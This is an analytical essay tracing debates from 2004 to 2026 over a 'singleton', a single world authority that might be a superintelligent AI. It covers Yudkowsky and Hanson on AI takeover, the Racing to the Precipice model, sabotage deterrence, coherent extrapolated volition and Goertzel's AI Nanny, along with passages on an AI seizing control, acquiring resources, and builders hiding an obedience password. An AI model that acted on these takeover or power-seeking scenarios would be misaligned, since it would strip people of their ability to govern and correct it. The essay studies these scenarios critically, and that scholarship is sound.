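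One reader objected that a walk through a tropical rainforest reveals very little fighting. Another answered that a tree's bark is armour against insects, and that its trunk exists to lift it above other trees competing for the same light. The trunk is a good example of waste without visible violence, because a forest of short trees would catch the same sunlight with less wood, but the first tall mutant would shade the others.

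How much rivals have to waste is less certain than Yudkowsky suggested. Countries now spend between 2% and 3% of world output on their armed forces, which leaves most of the economy for other purposes. The share could be much higher among posthumans if attack were far easier than defence. Yudkowsky and his readers argued about this and discussed defences such as scattering the parts of a mind so that an attacker would not know where to aim. The objection was that a mind scattered widely enough to escape most of a laser beam would also miss most of the sunlight it lived on. Nobody in 2008 could settle the question, and the case against a world of rivals depends a good deal on the answer.

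Yudkowsky also asked Hanson what he would do if a winner-take-all technology was coming, however unlikely Hanson thought it. He called this kind of plan for being wrong a line of retreat. People who cannot imagine coping with an unwelcome truth find it hard to judge whether it is true. Yudkowsky's own plan, if minds could not improve themselves quickly enough for anyone to take over, was to try to get uploads to set up a constitutional system under majority control before their descendants had to compete for the stars.

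This fallback is closer to Bostrom's 2004 argument than a sudden takeover would be. Posthuman selection happens gradually, and a world government that controlled it could form through negotiation. Negotiators would have limited time, because the longer they waited, the more wealth and votes would belong to the fast-multiplying types they wanted to tax.

### "Then I fight"

Hanson's first comment showed that he was less hostile to singletons than Yudkowsky had supposed. He agreed that it was "not obvious that we would not want a singleton", if people could choose the kind they wanted. But he was "quite wary" of the total war it might take to establish one.

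Asked about a line of retreat, Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win or, if that was impossible, to help those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky replied that this was no retreat, since a better reaction would be to ask how people could avoid a total war in that situation. He suggested that Hanson might, for instance, want regulations that slowed AI down in favour of improving human minds.

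Yudkowsky also complained that it was Hanson who had brought up total war. He compared their exchange to one in which a libertarian overhears his socialist friends' plans and accuses them of wanting babies to starve. The libertarian may be right about the consequences, but none of the socialists wants them, and the friends would do better to discuss why they expect different results. Yudkowsky thought that someone fighting a total war ought at some point to stab somebody in the throat. He added that by Hanson's own definition such a person never cooperates with the enemy, whereas he himself cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket.

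Hanson answered that a person who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but to an ant that understood what was happening it might look like total war. The person would also be in trouble if they had announced the plan and badly underestimated the ant. If new AIs could not easily take over, projects that said they intended to do so could needlessly provoke "serious and harmful conflict".

Hanson returned to the point in December. Yudkowsky had explained that his AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want rather than impose its builders' opinions. Hanson replied that many people would not be grateful and would see the attempt as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky thought one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. In another comment, Hanson imagined a dozen people of all races standing around a ring of absolute power on a pedestal. He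 said he would take the ring if he thought somebody else was about to take it and that he would use it better than they would. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson used "war" differently. Yudkowsky judged a project by what its members did and intended, whereas Hanson judged it by what outsiders would reasonably fear. Fear can lead outsiders to attack. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which Iraq described as a peaceful research facility, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A benevolent project to build a singleton could face the same kind of attack, and Yudkowsky's good intentions would not prevent it unless he could prove them to people who distrusted him.

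Yudkowsky and Hanson were also answering different questions. Yudkowsky was mostly defending life under a good singleton, while Hanson was mostly worried about how people would get there. James Miller, an economist who also wrote for the debate, suggested that they had different periods in mind. Hanson expected no group to dominate in the years after uploads appeared, and Yudkowsky expected one to dominate once machines far surpassed human intelligence. Both could be right if many years separated the two events.

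The remaining disagreement was about speed. In "Stuck In Throat", published the same day as "Singletons Rule OK", Hanson accepted that if nobody could prevent all other attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with an AI whose aims one really knew. He later told Yudkowsky that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition on those assumptions. But he found it hard to believe that an AI could go from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week, before anyone could react. If the process took two years and became visible after one, he said, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

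Their positions on speed make war likely at different times. A very fast takeover might be over before anyone could resist, and so avoid war, but the prospect of one gives every power a motive to attack long beforehand. A slow takeover gives everyone time to negotiate, but also time to attack. Hanson's preference for slow change therefore does not remove the danger he warned about, although it makes the mutual reassurance he wanted easier to arrange.

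### Mistakes that people can take back

Other commenters compared the harms of the two worlds. One asked Hanson whether a long struggle among superintelligent agents would kill more people than a quick takeover. This is a fair question, but the first takeover attempt might fail. A failed attempt might cause a war and leave the rivals in place, so the world would suffer both the war and the long struggle.

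Shulman had argued that people unsure about morality should prefer a singleton, since it can dissolve itself. The same reasoning applies to how a singleton forms. Nobody can undo a war that kills a large part of humanity, so the argument supports a singleton founded by agreement much better than one founded by conquest.

Shulman also suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky valued different things. A competitive future might contain more people, whereas a singleton might limit the population and let fewer people live longer. Hanson replied that he had not meant to lay out a moral position, only to express mild horror at encouraging total war, a reaction he had wrongly expected most people to share.

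Russell, the reader who had suggested that neighbours could threaten a torturer with lasers, rejected the claim that they could not see what the torturer was doing. He thought a healthy society could produce verifiable accounts of roughly how its members used their resources, and that nobody could build a solar system full of captives without using subcontractors or leaving other traces. Shulman objected that punishing abusers takes resources, which agents shaped by selection only to multiply would not spend. Abusers would therefore go unpunished in exactly the kind of future Bostrom feared. Russell answered that the punishers might recover what they spent if they could share out the offender's property.

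He also doubted that such agents would ever evolve, because colonising the universe takes so few generations. A population that doubles at every step needs only about 73 doublings to match the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. With the 1% advantage from the earlier example of the two upload types, 75 generations would raise the fast type's share from 1% to only about 2%, but a 10% advantage would raise it to about 93%. Uploads could also copy themselves many times within each colony, so the number of generations might be far higher.

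Shulman pointed out that one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton was a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own defence. Russell replied that in that case the world already has one, and nobody would object to keeping it. His reply exaggerates how much agreement exists, because existing norms do not reliably stop powerful states from doing what they want. But it suggests a way to avoid Hanson's war. People could strengthen shared rules and inspections gradually, without any single step looking like a seizure of power. It is doubtful that the result would ever be strong enough to control selection, since each power would have to accept taxes on its own fastest growers before its rivals had clearly done the same.

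### A race that nobody needs to fight

Shulman later helped develop a formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

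A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. This quantifies Hanson's idea that a war depends on how the parties see one another.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Suppose every team takes the same precautions *s*, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Replacing a rival as the winner is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

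*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More enmity and more teams both lower the precautions, while a larger *μ* raises them, because a team gains less from recklessness when ability matters more.

The paper also gives formulas for the cases in which teams know their own ability or every team's. The table uses all three formulas at *μ* = 1, where differences in ability can matter as much as precautions.

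| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Extra teams usually add risk, but they make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than precautions, because the winner is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and a little over 1% with five.

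Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. A complete merger would remove the danger, since a team without competitors has no reason to skimp on safety. This supports creating a single authority before the race instead of letting the winner become one. Openness complicates this peaceful route, however, because in the model it usually raises the risk unless it leads to an agreement. Bostrom had expected surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, and Hanson had hoped that leaks would keep rivals level. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

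The numbers come from assumptions, not from data on real projects. In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, and none can sabotage, bomb or inspect a rival. The model is therefore of little use for assessing the war Hanson feared. It adds the possibility that a race to build a singleton could end in disaster even if no team attacked another.

### Sabotage and talks, 2025 and 2026

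By 2025, attacks on rival projects had become part of a proposed strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. Its rivals would be in danger whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it, so they would have reason to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and contends that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends clear escalation ladders, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. It also notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive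 nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

This turns Hanson's ring into a policy in which everyone around the pedestal promises to stop whoever reaches for it. The policy would work only if rivals could detect a dangerous project and damage it in time, so it fits Hanson's two-year takeover much better than Yudkowsky's cliff. The threat of sabotage might also start the war it was meant to prevent. Even if the policy succeeded, the world would still have independent powers, and Bostrom's problem of selection among them would remain. The policy leaves agreement as the way to form a singleton.

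The agreements so far are modest. In September 2026 the United States and China held talks on AI while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's name for AI in general. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and President Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", though the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

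## 2004 to 2010: who would have the right to set such an authority up

If the presidents of the United States and China ever agreed to found a world authority, it would govern billions of people whom nobody had asked. Founding it peacefully would not give it legitimacy, meaning the right to rule as distinct from the power. The problem came up in the autumn of 2004, when Bostrom used SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences, to announce his paper.

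### A volunteer for all work and no fun

One subscriber, Sebastian Hagen, admitted that he was probably biased, because some of his possible future selves would pay the tax. Michael Wilson, replying on 1 October, quoted him as writing that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading.

Hagen wanted to do whatever had "objective moral relevance". He did not know what that was, so he planned to put more intelligence to work on the question, and a mind that stopped for games and conversation would answer it more slowly. He did not see why humour, love or sport should matter to the value of a human life. He also asked what right people had to call a society morally insignificant when they understood neither that society nor objective morality, if it existed.

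This complaint fits only part of the 2004 argument. Bostrom denies moral worth to a society without consciousness, but he allows that the drudges may be conscious. He objects that their lives would be poor and would crowd out better ones, so taxing them does not require judging their worth. He also mentions separate tax codes, an outright ban on creating the most dangerous types, and restrictions on what non-eudaemonic entities may own, which come closer to such a judgment. Under those restrictions, someone who uploaded and then gave up leisure might lose some of his property rights.

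Hagen would also be an awkward case for the officials in charge, because from the outside he would look like Bostrom's drudge. The drudge works to improve an economic statistic, while Hagen would be working on what he thought was the most important question, much as a monk or an obsessive scientist does.

Wilson asked, "From the perspective of the majority of humanity, why should we care?" He argued that once somebody had dealt with competition, slower problem-solving would only mean that things took longer, and there was no hurry. He also asked what else human life consisted of besides humour and love. Since people were already trying to avoid futures in which humanity died out, he said, they had to decide which future to aim for instead. He thought humanity's will should count in that choice, just as Hagen's should count in choosing his own future.

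The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hagen would be choosing for later versions of himself, whereas the majority would be choosing for Hagen too. Wilson also hadn't consulted the majority, very few of whom had heard of uploading. But Hagen's choice would affect other people, since his copies would compete with them for resources. Wilson thought that a cheerful willingness to become such a mind was an argument for Bostrom's singleton. He wanted to prevent Hagen from becoming one unless everyone affected understood and approved.

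A rule requiring everyone's consent favours whatever already exists. If the rule covers founding a singleton, Hagen can block it on his own, but if it covers becoming an All-Work-And-No-Fun mind, any one of his neighbours can block Hagen. Wilson applied the rule only to the change he disliked.

Wilson also doubted that a single overseer would end competition. Even under a "Sysop", an AI that would stop minds from doing nasty things to one another, he expected minds with subjective experience to go on competing with minds that lacked it, unless someone kept the two apart. Separating them would be much harder to justify than a tax, because the authority would have to assign every mind to one side and keep it there.

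### Despots with good intentions

The fullest early criticism came from Hughes (2010), a sociologist who had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, he argued that transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, had inherited a quarrel from the Enlightenment. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill held that people generally know how to pursue their own interests better than anyone else does, so society should leave them free and give them equal political power. Others wanted a strong ruler guided by reason. Voltaire, for example, preferred to be ruled by one lion than by a crowd of rats like himself. On this view, a king could be legitimate without his people's consent if he pursued their interests, which he and his advisers understood better than they did.

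Hughes's examples include Frederick II of Prussia and Joseph II of Austria, who promoted religious tolerance and modernised their states. He credits both with abolishing serfdom, but Frederick only eased it, and Prussia did not abolish it until 1807. Joseph's reign shows how little good intentions help a ruler whose subjects have not agreed to his plans. By early 1790 the Hungarian nobility was close to revolt, and Joseph withdrew most of his Hungarian reforms a few weeks before he died. A singleton would not have to back down, so both its good reforms and its mistakes would last longer than Joseph's.

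Hughes finds the same justification in Napoleon's rule, in European colonialism and among the transhumanists' own predecessors. In H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a "Dictatorship of the Air" takes over after a ruinous world war, rules benevolently for a century, eradicates religion and promotes science. People then overthrow it, and the state withers away. Hughes writes that for Wells, as for many transhumanists, the danger of catastrophe outweighed any preference for democracy.

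Hughes is gentler with Bostrom than with Yudkowsky. He calls the singleton a "global dictator", but he accepts that it might grow out of democratic self-government and remain accountable to humans. His main target is the idea of handing decisions to an AI. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that persuading majorities takes a long time and enormous effort, and that raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than pushing through global political change. Hughes objects that the money would pay for what Yudkowsky expected to be the last form of government humans would ever know.

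Hughes also cites surveys from 2005 and 2007 in which the World Transhumanist Association asked its members whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political orders, even if people might devise better ones later. A third of the respondents did not agree. Some of the movement's critics of democracy wanted as little government as possible, so this does not mean that a third wanted a benevolent dictator. Hughes cites Max More, who wrote that democratic arrangements "have no intrinsic value", and the billionaire Peter Thiel, who hoped to escape politics at sea, in space or online. Hughes says that neither had ever advocated enlightened despotism, and neither seems likely to support a world authority that taxes the fastest growers.

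Hughes's alternative is to make citizens more capable through cognitive enhancement, AI assistants and electronic communication. These would help ordinary people to know and pursue their own interests, which would weaken the case for anyone doing it on their behalf. He admitted that faith in democratic progress was hard to sustain in January 2010, when climate talks had collapsed and American health care reform, which Congress passed two months later, was apparently dead. His proposal answers the claim that people are too ignorant to govern themselves, but it does not help with Bostrom's problem, because even a perfectly informed country would lose ground if it taxed its fastest growers and its rivals did not.

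In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) had already gone further than Hughes. He accused futurists who expected godlike powers from technology of neglecting politics, which has to reconcile the incompatible aspirations of people who share a world. He wrote that nobody needed to adopt the perspective of a "would-be technocratic elite". Carrico and Hughes both defend democracy against experts, but Carrico does not discuss the singleton, and he rejects the style of forecasting that makes one seem necessary. Hughes shares much of that style and asks only that the outcome be democratic.

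### What people would want if they knew more

An AI that ruled the world would need a reason for people to accept its decisions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offered the most ambitious one in this debate. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts.

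Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to the whole of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had done more of their growing up together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would need more agreement to steer people into one particular future than to keep them out of one. If the distant, wiser descendants of today's people would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could grasp, the AI would have a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake but a poor reason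 to fill their lives with it. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

These rules would give Bostrom only part of what he wants. On reflection, most people might well agree that the future should contain conscious beings, so the AI could forbid a world of mindless outsourcers. Even that ban would take a good deal of agreement if most possible futures led to such a world. Subsidies for play and art would need more agreement, and a determined minority of people like Hagen might be able to block them.

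Hughes thought CEV resembled Marxism-Leninism, in which the masses suffer from false consciousness and the Party perfectly reflects their true will. He quoted Yudkowsky's reply to people who might disagree with the result, which was to imagine "the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition". Isaiah Berlin had warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can bully the actual people in the name of those selves. The comparison with the Party is a little unfair, because the Party's leaders decided what the workers really wanted and benefited from the answer, whereas CEV is meant to keep its builders from doing either.

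Yudkowsky had seen part of the danger. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he limited this rule to humans dealing with humans, who guess badly and enjoy running other people's lives. An AI might read Fred's mind accurately, though Fred cannot tell an accurate reading from a mistaken one. Yudkowsky conceded that calling something a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not make it one, since he could give the same name to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded its waving leaves.

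Wilson, who was sympathetic to the idea, worried that the process might destroy something people would consider important, without their present selves being able to recognise the loss or their extrapolated selves reporting it. He also doubted that the programmers could leave the machine alone, as Yudkowsky intended on ethical grounds. It would probably need many trial runs and corrections, and the programmers would see some of the possible futures along the way. Being able to rerun the process after seeing its results would give them considerable power over the outcome.

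The computer scientist Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, expected politics to interfere much earlier. He read Yudkowsky's institute as telling its followers to ignore politics and help it build AI before anyone else, although its competitors included Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense. If the institute did build it first, he expected the American government to take over the project. An AI meant to serve everybody might then serve whichever state seized it. He recalled George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and had his work placed under a secrecy order, which the government withdrew within months, after protests.

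Hibbard also thought that the extrapolation would probably fail to converge, because prediction yields a range of possible futures and no single volition may fit them all. He objected to computing a "final" answer in advance and preferred an AI that kept interacting with people and learning from their happiness and unhappiness. Yudkowsky did allow the result to change as people made new decisions, so the answer would not be quite as final as Hibbard feared. But after a mistake, people's actual reactions would keep influencing the AI under Hibbard's proposal, while under Yudkowsky's their protests would matter only if the extrapolation took them into account.

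Yudkowsky joked that his essay on coherent extrapolated volition had become badly out of date in two days, rather than the few weeks he had predicted. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought he had confused the question of how to start off a friendly AI with the question of what would make a nice place to live. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still presents the idea as a plan, but only for designers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

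### Kant, Rawls and Nagel on a world state

Philosophers argued about who could rightly govern the world long before anyone suggested that a machine might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) sets out the main positions, which differ on more than whether to oppose a world government.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant predicted that a world monarchy would lead to despotism and then anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. His ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he thought this unachievable in the conditions of his day. He therefore recommended a federation of sovereign republics that would keep the peace.

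In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the liberal philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government with the powers of a national one would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. But he rejected unlimited sovereignty and would let international bodies condemn states that violate human rights, impose sanctions on them and, in grave cases, intervene by force.

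In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that the full demands of social justice, such as limits on inequality, apply only among people who live under a common government that coerces them and claims to act in their name. Without a world government, he argues, people owe foreigners humanitarian help and respect for their basic rights, but not social justice. He thinks that, historically, power usually came first and legitimacy followed, as subjects made demands on existing rulers. If global justice ever comes, he expects it to come through effective but illegitimate institutions that people later reform.

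Rawls expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions rebel. A singleton could stop the rebellions, which leaves only despotism. Kant's distinction helps Bostrom more because it leaves room for a legitimate world republic. Nagel's account seems to help him most, since it would let the founders act first and earn their right to rule afterwards. But kings and colonial governments gave way because parliaments, strikers and independence movements could force them to. Nobody could force a singleton to give way, so there would be no reason to expect it to become legitimate.

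Michael Walzer's objection applies even to a global state that is not tyrannical. He argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions need a degree of separation that such a state would not permit, and that people pursue their diverse values best when many agents are pursuing them. Bostrom wants a singleton to protect valuable ways of life from competition, whereas Walzer would expect the singleton itself to wear them down. A religious community might reasonably fear both competition and a singleton.

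### Binding future majorities

Bostrom allows for a democratic singleton, but voters change their minds, and the control of selection cannot lapse for long. A singleton could therefore decide most things democratically, but it would have to prevent future voters from ending at least its control of selection.

Existing democracies also do this to some extent. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, a rule its drafters adopted after Hitler had used legal means to destroy the previous republic. But that rule protects Germans' ability to keep arguing about how to live, whereas a permanent tax on minds that give up leisure would decide part of that question for them.

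If voters could copy themselves and every copy had a vote, a fast-growing minority that disliked the tax could outvote everyone else within weeks. The singleton would have to ration either copies or votes, and if it rationed votes, it would rule a growing class of people who could not vote.

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that constitutions should expire after nineteen years. Copies would be an odd case for him because, unlike a child born under its parents' constitution, a new copy would remember agreeing to it. That memory would be some reason to hold the copy to the constitution, at least until its opinions had drifted from the original's.

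An invented example shows how much drift could matter. Suppose the tax exactly cancels the fast growers' advantage and 99% of voters support it at the start. In each generation, one supporter in a thousand changes sides, and nobody changes back. After *n* generations, the share of voters still supporting the tax is 0.99 × 0.999ⁿ. The table shows how long the tax survives under three rules for repealing it.

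| Votes needed for repeal | Generations until repeal | Time at one generation a day | Supporters left at repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 683 | 1.9 years | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 1,088 | 3 years | 33% |
| Nine-tenths | 2,291 | 6.3 years | 10% |

The strictest rule keeps the tax in place a little more than three times as long as a simple majority would, and by the end a tenth of the population is imposing it on the rest. Support would never fall if as many voters returned to it as abandoned it, but nobody can promise that without controlling what people come to believe.

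### Whose idea of a valuable life

Even a large and lasting majority would have to justify the tax to the minority. Bostrom's singleton pays for a way of life because that way of life is good, and many liberals deny that a state may do this. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a state may not tax people to support the arts merely because great art is valuable. He made an exception for cases where people agree almost unanimously on both the project and how to share its cost.

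The exception seems to fit one of Bostrom's reasons for intervening, that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good. The people who want it could agree to tax themselves, but this would not stop selection. In the earlier example of two types of upload, 100 ordinary uploads leave 200 successors and 100 fast ones leave 202. If the ordinary uploads tax only one another, some gain what others lose, and they still leave 200 on average. They could catch up by working harder and playing less, but the policy is supposed to spare them that. Otherwise, the money has to come from the fast type. While that type is rare, it would have to give up only about 1% of its growth, but it would be paying for something it never wanted.

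Preventing harm to others might be a better justification. A state can limit pollution without telling factory owners how to live, and unlimited copying would push everyone's income towards subsistence. That harm would be enough to justify a charge on each new copy, the same for a poet as for a drudge. But the charge would not stop people from renting out one part of their minds after another to get richer, until nobody was conscious, because this adds no copies. To prevent this, an authority would have to rule that consciousness matters.

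Far more people would accept that ruling than a list of worthwhile pastimes. A singleton might protect consciousness and let everyone, including Hagen, decide whether to have fun. This would prevent the worse of Bostrom's two scenarios but do much less to prevent the other. It seems the most defensible version of his proposal, although officials would still need a reliable way to tell which minds are conscious.

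### Consent by degrees or after a disaster

Bostrom thinks that support for a singleton could grow gradually or after a catastrophe. He sees a long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations, and in 2005 he thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. Even if the trend is real, many of those larger units grew by conquest, so it is poor evidence that a singleton would form by consent.

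Fear does not reliably produce agreement either. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, under a constitution that governments and nations had approved. That year the United States proposed a narrower international authority to own or control dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. Both the American and Soviet governments understood the danger, but neither trusted the other with the transition. The Soviet Union refused the proposal, partly because the United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working.

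In the political scientist Alexander Wendt's theory, consent to a world state builds up over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that states struggle for recognition from one another as individuals do, and that this struggle will end only when a world state recognises and protects every person and group. Such a state would need a binding way to make decisions and a common response to threats, but countries could keep their own armies, cultures and economies. On this theory, a singleton that taxed eudaemonic minds differently from the rest would not end the struggle, because the minds it ranked lower would go on demanding equal status.

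Bostrom's other reply is that a singleton could do very little, like his discreet machine that enforces only a few background conditions. A singleton this limited would have less to justify. Thomas Pogge's proposal to divide authority, giving world institutions the last word on some matters and states on others, would also help. But posthuman selection can work through trade and copying even in a perfectly secure world, so a singleton that only kept the peace would let it continue. To stop it, a singleton would have to govern much more than security.

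### Shares and constitutions

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom returned to the question of who should have a say. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. He proposed that one or more companies develop it under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide. He compared this with a national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964. He argued that companies and shares are familiar institutions that could be ready quickly and would give people abroad a stake in the project's success.

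Hanson had similarly proposed in 2008 that rival projects buy shares in one another. Shared ownership may make sabotage and war less attractive, but it gives the owners little right to rule. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, and would own about 2% of the project if people invested in proportion to their wealth. Shareholders would also depend on the host government to respect their property, and a company with superhuman AI might become too powerful for any government to regulate.

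Intelsat's history is more encouraging. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American member started with 61% of the votes. The others pressed for better terms, which took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. They had some bargaining power because the United States wanted a single worldwide network and because they could eventually have launched their own satellites. Members of a project becoming a singleton would lose that power as the project succeeded, so they would need fair terms at the beginning.

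The essay *time to think about asi constitutions* recommends starting on such terms now by drafting a constitution for superintelligence. It also criticizes CEV for relying on rather strong assumptions that human values converge. A constitution has the advantage that people can read it before they accept it, unlike an extrapolation of their own future wishes. Its drafters would still have to decide how hard it should be to amend. In a population with a new generation every day, a bad decision could do its damage within a few years.

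## 2011 to 2013: whether it would work, and how to weigh it against the danger

By 2010, critics had described most of the ways a singleton could go wrong. But a world without one is dangerous too, so their objections did not settle whether anyone should build one. Between 2011 and 2013, a few writers began to compare the two dangers and to ask whether a singleton would solve the problems supposed to justify it.

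### A nanny for two hundred years

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes a machine that would govern the world for at most 200 years, then have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. Ben Goertzel ran two AI companies and was a fellow of the institute that Hughes and Bostrom had founded. His machine would exceed people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed apes. He called this only mildly superhuman, though apes have very little influence over what people do. The machine would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary necessities, and it would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority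 would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

In Bostrom's terms, this is a temporary machine singleton. Goertzel hoped for a Singularity, in which machines far surpass human intelligence and transform the world, but nobody knew how to bring about a good one. The nanny would keep people safe while they worked out how.

Goertzel's argument for an AI nanny has five premises. The first is that nobody can halt the advance of technology. The second and third are that, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and governments become less able to keep watch on them. The fourth is that a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The fifth, a value judgement, is that permanently restricting new technology is undesirable. Goertzel thought the first four were likely but not certain.

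The most serious objection was to the claim that a nanny would be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel had already answered the stronger claim that a nanny would be harder to build. He pointed out that it would not have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself, and he was right that this removes one very hard problem. But a nanny would still have to judge what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, which is a small version of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. It would also have to recognise dangerous research anywhere in the world, and a mistake in either task could do harm for two centuries.

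Goertzel had heard the complaint that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the machine took over, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his whole answer was "Oops." The machine would have to take account of thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals, but he admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction too.

He was less convincing on why the machine would not grab power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to acquire resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that the argument was mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing with rough equals, and the nanny would have none. But resources help with nearly any goal, whether or not there are rivals. A machine whose goals included ending scarcity and preventing every threat to its work could always use more.

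Goertzel accepted that somebody would have to install the AI nanny, either through much closer cooperation among powerful governments or by imposing it without asking. Some people worried that the builders would secretly include a password that made it obey them. He answered that others who suspected this would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, so the builders had good reason not to include one. But an honest team could not easily prove that it hadn't, so it would be in the same danger. He thought an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk.

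One of his readers doubted that the nanny would arrive first and expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike. Another thought that dreams of "superhuman patriarchs" helped legitimise existing oppression.

Goertzel suggested launching the nanny again if its two centuries ran out before a solution was found. But his list of goals makes no exception to the handover, so people would have to intervene before the machine gave control to whichever more intelligent AI was available. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allowed for a nanny that prevented the Singularity forever. That seems to be the permanent restriction he had called undesirable a year earlier.

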